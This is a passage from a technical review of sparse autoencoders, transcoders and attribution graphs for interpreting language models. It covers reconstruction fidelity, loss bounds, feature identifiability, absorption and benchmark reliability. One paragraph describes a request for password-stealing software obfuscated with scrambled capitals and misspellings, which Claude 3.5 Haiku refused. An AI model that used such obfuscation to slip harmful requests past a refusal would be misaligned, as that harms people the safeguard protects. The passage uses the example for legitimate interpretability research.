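| 28 | 7.8 | 78% | 3.1 | 50% |
| 30 | 6.2 | 92% | 1.1 | 67% |

At layer 30, near the end of the network, the SAE recovers 92 per cent of the loss, but the top prediction changes for one token in three. With this SAE, the model also has a higher loss than the much smaller Gemma-2B without one (5.94 bits), though the comparison is rough because the two models tokenize text differently.

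Substitution at early layers could do badly because their SAEs are worse or because later layers amplify the errors. To separate these causes, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the original and substituted networks after zero, one, two and more further layers. At layers 4 and 8, the difference was noticeable from the start and grew severely within one or two layers. At layers 24 to 30, it started small and hardly grew, so both causes contribute.

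The figures for early layers may still make the reconstructions look worse than they are, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the strongest features for each token (64 in the main runs), and an SAE may have followed a different rule in training. The choice of layer made much less difference for GPT-2 Small.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern in a large set of SAEs for Qwen3 models. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, SAEs for the first two layers preserved most of the model's performance. Performance dropped sharply for the next few layers and then gradually improved with depth, so early layers are not always the hardest to replace.

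Their results also show that reconstruction error is a poor measure of how well behaviour is preserved. Doubling the number of active features from 80 to 160 barely changed the share of variance explained but generally improved the loss. In the 4-billion-parameter model, SAEs for the outputs of attention layers explained a large share of the variance but preserved performance less well than SAEs for MLP outputs, which explained notably less in the middle layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP layers process each position separately. Errors in attention outputs may matter more, but then an analyst can't use the same threshold for explained variance for both kinds of layer.

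### What the reconstruction misses

Reconstruction errors are likely to be systematic, because a dictionary of limited size has no entries for many rare concepts and will miss the same ones every time. Small random errors, by contrast, would mostly cancel out in later calculations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call the unexplained part of a model's mechanisms "dark matter". In one of their examples, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software after the request was written with scrambled capitals and misspellings. On the scrambled words, almost everything that influenced the refusal was reconstruction error. An average over ordinary text would hardly reflect this failure, although unusual requests like this are among those that people most want to explain.

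Another way to look for missing information is to train a classifier, or probe, on SAE features and compare it with one trained on raw activations. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues did this for 113 yes-or-no tasks in 2025 and found that probes on SAE features did not beat ordinary logistic regression on raw activations. This doesn't prove that the reconstruction lost the information, because a probe limited to a few features also fails if the SAE has spread a concept over dozens of them.

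Two reconstructions with the same error can preserve different information. Suppose one input has the activation (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). One SAE rebuilds the first activation as (1.5, 0) and the second perfectly. Another SAE rebuilds the first perfectly and the second as (0, 1.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and use one feature per input, but each distorts a readout of a different coordinate. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that such pairs always exist for linear readouts fitted with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression).

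Deshpande therefore adds a term to the training objective. If X contains a batch of n activations as rows, the matrix

K = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

turns any list of target values into the predictions of the best ridge readout, where λ sets the penalty. The new term compares the predictions from the original activations with those from the reconstructions, for many random targets. Losing a direction of strength σ completely costs σ² under squared error but (σ²/(σ² + nλ))² under the new term. With nλ = 1, a direction with σ² = 100 costs 100 times as much as one with σ² = 1 under squared error, and only about four times as much under the new term. Weak directions that a readout could still use therefore count for more.

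On GPT-2 Small, this reduced the distortion of readouts by 10.6 to 11.4 per cent in three pairs of training runs, with practically the same reconstruction error. On average, the effect of substitution on the output was no worse than with ordinary SAEs, within a margin fixed beforehand. But the new SAEs did worse on a standard test in which the model must identify which of two people receives something. In a trial on another model, probes restricted to a few features also failed to improve.

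That is less surprising than it sounds, because the added term allows the readout to be retrained on the reconstruction. Applying the same rotation to every activation would leave all ridge predictions unchanged, but it would ruin the output of the later layers, whose weights stay fixed. Deshpande keeps the squared error in the objective for this reason. His method is useful for training probes on reconstructions, but it only partly fixes failures of the substitution test.

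### A guarantee for the model's loss

The substitution test covers only a sample of text. To get a guarantee for all text from the same source, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used the SAE to derive an upper bound on the original model's average loss. They first average each prediction with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, so that one very improbable token can't produce an enormous loss. The losses in the table above include this averaging. For Llama-3-8B, any two losses can then differ by at most Δ = 16.97 bits.

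Next, they run the SAE on a separate collection of text and put every feature that is ever among the strongest into a pool. The bound is

model's loss ≤ loss with the pooled SAE + reconstruction loss gap + Δη

The pooled SAE may use only features from the pool. The reconstruction loss gap is the average absolute difference between the model's loss with and without the full SAE. η is the probability that a new piece of text needs a feature outside the pool.

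On any piece of text, the full SAE and the pooled one give identical outputs unless the text needs a feature outside the pool, in which case their losses differ by at most Δ. The model's loss with the pooled SAE is therefore at most its loss with the full SAE, plus Δ if the text needs such a feature. Averaging over all text gives the bound.

At layer 30, the terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits, or about 7.17 in total. An allowance for sampling error with 10,000 test pieces raises this to 7.92. Testing the model directly, without an SAE, gives a much tighter bound of 5.50 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this, and they use their bound to find out whether the SAE preserves enough of the model's behaviour to support any guarantee.

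The paper calls the bound non-vacuous if it is below the loss of a uniform guess, which is a very low standard. Because substitution usually raises the loss, the loss with the SAE is roughly the model's own loss plus the gap, so the bound includes the gap twice. With complete coverage and unlimited test data, an SAE passes if the gap is below (16.97 − 5.29)/2, or 5.84 bits. A gap that large divides the typical probability of the right token by more than 50.

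Layers 20, 24, 28 and 30 passed, even though substitution at layer 20 preserved the top prediction only 36 per cent of the time. Layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 could not pass with any amount of test data. Layer 16 failed narrowly, with 17.05 bits against 16.97, and would have passed if the pool had covered every test piece.

Coverage depends heavily on how much text the pool contains. With the same SAE at layer 30, increasing the pool from 0.28 to 2.24 million tokens reduced the share of uncovered pieces from 25 to 0.3 per cent and the bound from 12.1 to 7.9 bits. The separate terms are therefore more useful than the verdict.

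Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also make claims only about predictions, not about what the features mean. In one of their examples, Llama-3-8B was given premises implying that an enzyme is not insoluble, and it continued with the beginning of "insoluble". When the SAE rebuilt the activation at layer 24, the most active features included one for words such as "dissolve" and "soluble", but the model's top prediction was "a". Someone reading the features would have found a sensible explanation for "insoluble", even though the model no longer predicted that word from the rebuilt activation.

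### From activations to computations

An SAE describes a network's activations but not how the network computes one set of activations from another. Researchers study that computation with transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the layer's input and is trained to make its reconstruction m̂ match the layer's output m. Its feature strengths z therefore represent steps in a computation.

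Similar features often appear in several successive layers, which makes explanations long and repetitive. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the activation at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, a software library for training such transcoders, write the rebuilt output of layer L as

m̂_L = V₁z₁ + V₂z₂ + … + V_L z_L + b

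with a separate matrix V for each pair of source and target layers.

Replacing all of a model's MLP layers in this way gives a replacement model. This is a much harder test than substituting one activation, because each layer receives inputs that already contain the errors of earlier layers. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features for a small 18-layer language model. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original model's in half of the test cases. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but without high confidence. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which also includes tokens that the original predicts with high confidence.

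### Exact by construction

Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt, because a replacement model that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. They record the transcoder's error at every layer and token position and add it back as a constant. They also hold constant the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from the others, and the factors that rescale activations. On that prompt, the local model's activations and outputs exactly match the original model's.

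Adding the transcoder's error back to its output always reproduces the MLP's output exactly, so the match is not evidence for the features. Suppose an MLP's output is 10 and the transcoder rebuilds it as 7. The error is 3, and adding it back gives 10. A transcoder with no features would rebuild the output as 0, and adding back its error of 10 would also give 10. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match also holds only for the given input, because the errors for another input are different.

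The local model serves as the basis for an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the possible outputs. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

When attention and rescaling are held fixed, these contributions add up exactly to the value of t before its threshold. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph, they found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and a more direct path from "Dallas" to the answer.

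Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The graph can show that an error contributed to "say Austin", but nobody can interpret the error or trace it back to the prompt. Sparse feature circuits, an earlier kind of graph built from SAE features, also keep the error terms for accuracy. Including them lets one measure how much of the graph they account for.

### Replacement and completeness scores

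Ameisen and colleagues use two scores for this. They first take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. The replacement score is the total strength of all paths that lead from the prompt to the output through features alone. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that does not come from errors, averaged with more weight for nodes that influence the output more. (It has nothing to do with the completeness of Yeh and colleagues.)

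Suppose the output gets 0.8 of its input from one feature and 0.2 from an error, and the feature gets 0.5 of its input from the prompt and 0.5 from another error. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The completeness score averages the non-error shares, 0.8 and 0.5, with a weight of 1 for the output and 0.8 for the feature, which gives (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)/1.8, or about 0.67.

The replacement score falls with each additional step in a path, so it depends strongly on path length. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report similar completeness for the cross-layer transcoder (0.80) and for separate transcoders for each layer (0.78), but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the corresponding path length gives 0.60 and 0.40,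 close to the reported replacement scores. Shorter paths could therefore explain most of the difference between them.

A shorter path is easier to read but may not match what the network does. For a prompt about Copenhagen, the separate transcoders gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at the first layer. The longer graph also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other. If the original model also does this, the shorter graph leaves out part of the model's mechanism.

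Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, although the transcoders explain only 70 to 80 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs. They tried training directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy.

Both scores apply to full graphs, which are far too large to read. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues show how completeness falls as they remove the less influential nodes and count them as errors.

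| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams in published case studies are simpler still. Researchers group nodes by hand and leave out parts they consider uninteresting, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these final diagrams. A replacement score of 0.8 for the full graph therefore doesn't apply to the diagram that people read.

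### What a high score can't show

The scores also don't measure how the model chose where to attend, since the local model takes its attention patterns from the original. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku picked option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. According to the graph, it answered "B" because of a feature that is active on the text after "(B)". This is correct but leaves out how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, which depended on attention. The graph could have left this out even if it had no error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

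An exact match on one prompt does not mean that the local model works like the original. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both models in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. Larger dictionaries did not reduce the discrepancies, and they made those in size worse. They suspect that this is partly because the local model keeps the rescaling factors fixed, while in the original these factors change with the disturbance.

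### Neurons in disguise

Transcoders became popular because single MLP neurons seemed too polysemantic to serve as units of explanation. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features are close copies of such neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron.

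In 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were rare in early layers but accounted for roughly half or more of feature activity in late layers. In the late layers of Gemma 3, their share of activity rose from 58 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter model to 83 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter model. In attribution graphs, they also made up at least 40 per cent of the nodes in the last third of the layers, except in one case where they made up about 38 per cent.

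Neuron features also seem to be the part of a transcoder that works most like the original layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder, which describe how each output changes when each input changes slightly. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached 0.05. Those other features improve the reconstruction of the output without making the transcoder respond to small changes as the MLP does. The test covers only very small changes, so some of these features may still matter in larger interventions.

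An alternative to transcoders kept only the most active neurons for each token and added a trained linear map to correct the layer's output. The resulting model had a lower KL divergence from the original than one with transcoders, despite a much larger reconstruction error. The comparison is not entirely even, because the linear map was trained directly to lower KL divergence, which would favour the neurons if the transcoders were trained only to reduce reconstruction error. The result still shows that a worse reconstruction can give more faithful behaviour.

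Like the list of all neurons that Kůr and colleagues describe, a graph that includes every neuron gets a perfect replacement score, but nobody could read it. The score therefore means little unless one also reports how many features the explanation uses. With 10 to 100 active units per token, only some transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons.

Transcoders find some concepts that single neurons don't represent cleanly. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular pairs of words. The text that most activated the chosen neurons almost never contained the right pair, although classifiers using neurons appeared to detect the pairs almost perfectly. For transcoder features, the most activating text contained the right pair in 76 per cent of cases. In a prompt about the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several unrelated meanings were active, while the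 transcoder combined two to four neurons at a time into features specifically for "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model really represents such features.

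## Are the extracted concepts the network's own?

A dictionary of concepts can rebuild several activations exactly and still contain the wrong concepts. Suppose a layer produces (1, 0) for a red ball, (0, 1) for a blue cube and (1, 1) for a red cube. Each of the dictionaries below rebuilds all three activations exactly, without using negative strengths.

| Object | Plain: (1, 0), (0, 1) | Skewed: (2, −1), (−1, 2) | Enlarged: (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
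|---|---|---|---|
| red ball | 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.33 | 1, 0, 0 |
| blue cube | 0, 1 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0, 1, 0 |
| red cube | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Substituting any of these reconstructions leaves the network's output unchanged, so we can't tell from the substitution test which dictionary the network uses, or whether it uses any of them. To choose between them, we need assumptions about what true features are like.

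### What could single out one dictionary

Sparsity is the usual assumption. Over the three objects, the skewed dictionary has six active entries, the plain one four and the enlarged one three. Choosing the sparsest dictionary therefore rules out the skewed one, but it also selects the enlarged one, with its separate entry for "red cube", over the plain pair. Even if the dictionary is limited to two entries, the plain pair isn't the only sparsest choice when strengths can be negative. The pair (1, 0) and (1, 1) also has four active entries, because the blue cube is (1, 1) minus (1, 0).

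More varied data would help. If red cubes also appear at (1, 2), (3, 1) and in many other proportions, a "red cube" vector fits only one of them. The plain pair of "red" and "cube" vectors is then the sparsest, as long as purely red and purely cubic activations are each more common than any one mixture.

The vectors must also not be too similar in direction. Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and the activation is (1, 0.05). Either vector alone reconstructs the activation with an error of 0.05, so two SAEs with this dictionary could report different concepts.

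### What the theorems assume and prove

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and almost the same strengths, apart from the order and signs of the entries. They prove that a stable dictionary is not enough, because for some dictionaries every sufficiently accurate encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different entries on some inputs.

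To exclude such cases, they borrow a condition from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. For a dictionary D and a sparse list of strengths z, it requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

with a small δ. For two vectors of length 1, the smallest possible δ is the absolute cosine between them, so "red" and "orange" at 45 degrees give 0.71. A large dictionary has far too many combinations to check, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for the entries that two observed activations use between them. They also assume a low reconstruction error, densely sampled data and enough variety that no two concepts always occur together. Under these conditions, they prove that the strengths are nearly identifiable. Their modified SAEs, which allow negative strengths so that one entry can cover a direction and its opposite, were more stable than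 standard ones and had a lower reconstruction error.

Agreement between runs is necessary but not sufficient for finding the network's own features. PCA normally gives the same vectors every time, but those vectors are always at right angles to each other, so they can't all match the true features when the true features are not.

Squires and Ravikumar ask whether the activations determine the hidden concepts that produced them. In one of their examples, there are only two activations, u and v, each occurring half the time. Two accounts predict exactly these frequencies. In the first, concept c always produces u and concept d always produces v. In the second, concept a is present three quarters of the time and produces u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while concept b is present the remaining quarter of the time and always produces v. When v occurs, the concept must be d under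 the first account, but is equally likely to be a or b under the second.

Their main theorem assumes that every permitted model applies a one-to-one function to the concepts and then adds the same kind of noise. The concepts are then ambiguous only up to changes that fit both the permitted distributions and the permitted functions. For example, rotating independent, normally distributed concept strengths of equal variance doesn't change their distribution, so if any invertible linear function is permitted, the rotated concepts explain the activations equally well. The theorem makes such ambiguities easier to find, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular SAE finds the network's own concepts.

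*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) gives a more optimistic result for networks whose training reaches the best possible solution. It assumes that hidden variables determine the class probabilities through linear scores, and that an invertible function turns these variables into the input. If the layer has at least as many dimensions as the scores depend on, the part of the activation that affects the output must be linear in the hidden variables. With fewer dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear.

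To recover each variable from such a linear mixture, Zhou and Klindt also assume that at most k variables are nonzero at once and that no combination of 2k or fewer of their vectors cancels to zero. In the enlarged dictionary above, three vectors cancel, since (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (1, 1) = 0. The condition therefore holds if only one concept can be present at a time, but fails if two can be, which is when (1, 1) becomes ambiguous. The theorem gives some reason to expect SAEs to work, but it assumes the vectors are known, and an SAE has to learn them too.

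*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet under the usual SAE objective, assuming an ideal encoder but nothing about how the activations arose. One consequence is that no optimal feature is active only when another is. This is a problem if the network represents "dog" as an addition to "animal".

### Absorption, splitting and hedging

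Suppose the network represents "animal" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the animal is a dog. A cat then has the activation (1, 0) and a dog has (1, 1).

| Dictionary | Active on a cat | Active on a dog | Total strength on a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal (1, 0), dog (0, 1) | animal | animal, dog | 2 |
| animal (1, 0), dog (0.71, 0.71) | animal | dog | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries are exact, but the penalty favours the lower row, where the "dog" entry has absorbed the "animal" component. The "animal" entry therefore no longer activates on dogs. Someone naming it from its strongest examples, such as cats and horses, would still call it "animal" and might conclude that the network doesn't recognise dogs as animals. David Chanin and colleagues named this effect feature absorption.

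In feature splitting, several narrow dictionary entries replace a broad one. Dorrell cites a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, which became separate features for digits, letters and encoded ASCII characters in a larger SAE. The SAE's objective would split a general concept of base64 even if the network had one, so the split is not evidence that the network lacks it. Dorrell finds that with an unlimited dictionary, every direction in which data lie gets its own entry.

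SAEs that are too small have a different problem, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging. If half of the animals are dogs and the dictionary has room for only one vector, the best choice is about (0.85, 0.53), which mixes some "dog" into "animal". This lowers the mean squared error to 0.19, from 0.5 with the true "animal" vector. Adding a second vector removes the need for hedging, but the sparsity penalty then causes absorption, so changing the dictionary size doesn't fix both problems.

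### A test with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs find true features under favourable conditions. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation by combining about 20 of them, chosen independently and given varying strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones.

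The comparison covered four types of SAE. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths for each activation. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so the number kept can vary between activations. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned vector. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit allows fewer alternative solutions.

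In real networks, a few features are common and most are rare. When feature frequencies varied this way, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance, so this measure did not distinguish them. But TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

The test is harsh in that its features interfere strongly with one another. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 add noise of about √20 × 0.1, or 0.45, to the dot product with any other feature's vector. About 40 absent features would then score above 1, the expected score of a feature that is present. An encoder based on dot products can't pick the right 20 even if it has the true dictionary. By the same rough estimate, only about five absent features would score above 1 in an SAE with 160 active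 entries out of 73,728 in 2,304 dimensions, the size that Korznikov and colleagues used for a real model. They argue that realistic data would only be harder, because real features are correlated, but this estimate suggests it would be easier.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is an artificial benchmark that includes correlated features and hierarchies like "animal" and "dog". Korznikov and colleagues also ran their SAEs on it. With 20 active entries, all the SAEs explained at least 77 per cent of the variance, but the average cosine between true features and their closest learned vectors was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

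Chanin (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026) got better matches, with average cosines of 0.56 to 0.79 for nearly all of 35 SAEs trained with the benchmark's recommended settings. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Chanin paired each learned vector with one true feature and so left out the features the SAE had no room for. Still, training settings may matter as much as the type of SAE.

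### Random weights that score almost as well

Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions that had partly random weights. The first version kept the decoder's vectors fixed at their random starting values. The second let each decoder vector move, but only while its cosine with its starting value stayed at least 0.8. The third kept the encoder's directions random and trained only its thresholds and the decoder. If the usual scores measure real discovery, all three versions should score much worse than a trained SAE.

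The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active entries on the language model Gemma-2-2B. Interpretability is how accurately a language model predicts from a feature's written description whether the feature is active on a text. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the one or five most relevant features. Editing is the score on RAVEL, a test of targeted changes to facts.

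| SAE | Variance explained | Interpretability | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| decoder fixed | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| decoder near its start | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| encoder fixed | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. That is too strong, because no single baseline did as well as the trained SAE on every test. The probing figure comes from the baseline with a fixed decoder, and the editing figure comes from the one whose decoder is kept near its starting values. With five features, the best baseline trailed by 0.05. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs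 were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

The editing scores are less informative for the other two layers, where every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because the score averages success at changing one fact with success at leaving others alone.

The design of the baselines suggests that the tests are too weak to tell good concepts from bad ones, rather than that the concepts SAEs find are arbitrary. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a feature is active. The encoder determines this, and it can still learn when the decoder is fixed, so the baseline with a fixed encoder is the better control. It scored 0.64 in probing, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing, and only about 30 per cent of its features had an interpretability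 score above 0.7. That is a clear gap, though random directions still did surprisingly well, probably because a few of the 73,728 will correlate with almost any topic.

The decoder that stays near its random start can still partly align with true features, although Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance it could match a given one exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. A cosine limit of 0.8 lets a vector turn by up to 37 degrees. In 2,304 dimensions, nearly all random vectors start almost at right angles to a given true feature, so a vector can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with it, compared with about 0.02 by chance. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68. Much of the performance remains even then, so the argument against the tests holds. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a critique of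 evaluation, not a verdict against SAEs.

### How reliable are the benchmarks?

The probing and editing tests belong to SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. Chanin audited six of its measures, partly by running them five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Two single runs of the one-feature probing test must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller, so this test couldn't have distinguished the trained SAE from the one with a fixed decoder. The threshold is 0.016 for interpretability and 0.004 for a newer version of the probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5. These thresholds come from a different SAE for the same layer of Gemma, so they are only a guide, but repeating Korznikov and colleagues' comparison with the newer test seems worthwhile.

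Two other measures did worse. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing the features for one class harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes. Spurious correlation removal checks whether removing features can correct a biased classifier. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. On artificial data, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. Ordinary probing tracked the true quality of an SAE reasonably well, but with 16 features nearly every trained SAE, including those with mediocre dictionaries, scored above 0.99 on the simplest tasks.

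Trained dictionaries beat random ones more clearly in other comparisons. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaced an SAE's encoder with a random one of the same width. On biomedical matching tasks, the trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1. The control was imperfect because 11 per cent of the random features never became active in the sample used to set their threshold. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), SAEs for the image network DINOv2 rebuilt activations better than SAEs with random decoders and used fewer active features. SAE features also did better than random mixtures of them in Ma and colleagues' rotation control, described earlier. These results show that the learned vectors are better than random ones, but not that they are the network's own.

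### Training the same SAE again

If an SAE discovers something in the network, a second SAE with different random starting weights should find it too. According to Chanin, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained such pairs in 2025 and found that the two SAEs shared only about 30 per cent of their features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of them, and 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but it levelled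 off at about 8 per cent.

The unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39 per cent of unstable features and 11 per cent of stable ones. Stable features more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

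The individual vectors changed from run to run, but the subspace they spanned was largely the same. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 features almost every time. Those in the plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing, since many sets of vectors describe the same plane about equally well. An analyst could therefore reliably report the plane, but not its individual vectors, which vary with the starting weights. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this probably doesn't explain every unstable feature in GPT-2.

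A more stable SAE can also be less accurate. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features (0.3 per cent) but explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for TopK. TopK also recovered by far the most true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test. A feature can even recur in every run and still be wrong. The "dog" vector that absorbs "animal" satisfies the training objective better, so many runs would probably find it.

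### Changing the size of the dictionary

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* compares eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features. The researchers inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction. Features unlike any in the smaller SAE (cosine similarity below 0.7) tended to improve reconstruction because they added information the smaller SAE lacked. Features similar to existing ones tended to worsen reconstruction because they duplicated information already there. Replacing the old features with the similar new ones avoided this duplication. The researchers could move step by step from one SAE to the next by adding some features and replacing others.

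Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but large ones merge simpler concepts, as in the earlier "blue square" example. The vector for "Einstein" likewise splits into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The researchers doubt that there is a correct size and recommend trying several for each task. Peng and colleagues found that many features in text-embedding models persist in every larger dictionary, so the choice of size may matter less for those features.

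### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. These models had learned no concepts, but their SAE features received interpretability scores similar to those for trained models, and the other quality measures were also broadly similar. The later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim to "many settings".

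A random network gives different words different activations, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on the word "dog", and a description of that feature will be accurate. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter reports that several researchers accepted the result on random networks but attributed part of it to the automated scoring. The commenter is also not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. If so, a feature's clear meaning is weak evidence that the network learned the concept.

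Comparing SAE training runs distinguishes trained networks from random ones much better. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that were stable across runs fell sharply, although the features could still get high interpretability scores. Checking reproducibility is therefore useful even when a feature has a good description, though it can't detect absorption.

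### More stable dictionaries

Several groups have tried to make SAEs learn similar dictionaries from one run to the next. Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs in 2025, in which each dictionary vector must be a weighted average of real activations. In the example with the red ball and the two cubes, this rules out the skewed vectors (2, −1) and (−1, 2), because no weighted average of the three activations points in either direction. It doesn't rule out (1, 1), so "red cube" could still get its own entry. Nelson and colleagues report that the constraint made dictionaries more similar between runs, but caution that SAEs with similar dictionaries can still assign different strengths to the same activation.

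Other researchers have grouped features by how often they should be active, put them in a fixed order of importance, or trained SAEs on text that the model itself generated. Gerasimov and colleagues instead collected features from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and used the most reproducible ones to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, this more stable SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, though the method required training several SAEs first.

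One can also accept that several dictionaries are valid. If a concept occupies a plane, as the weekdays do, any suitable set of vectors in that plane correctly describes where an activation lies, and a coarse dictionary may suit one task while a fine one suits another. This position is reasonable for detecting topics or summarising a dataset, but harder to defend when the explanation is about what the network would do without a concept. In the absorption example, removing "dog" from the activation (1, 1) leaves (1, 0), an animal, with one dictionary and (0, 0), nothing, with the other.

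## Does changing a concept change the output as the explanation says?

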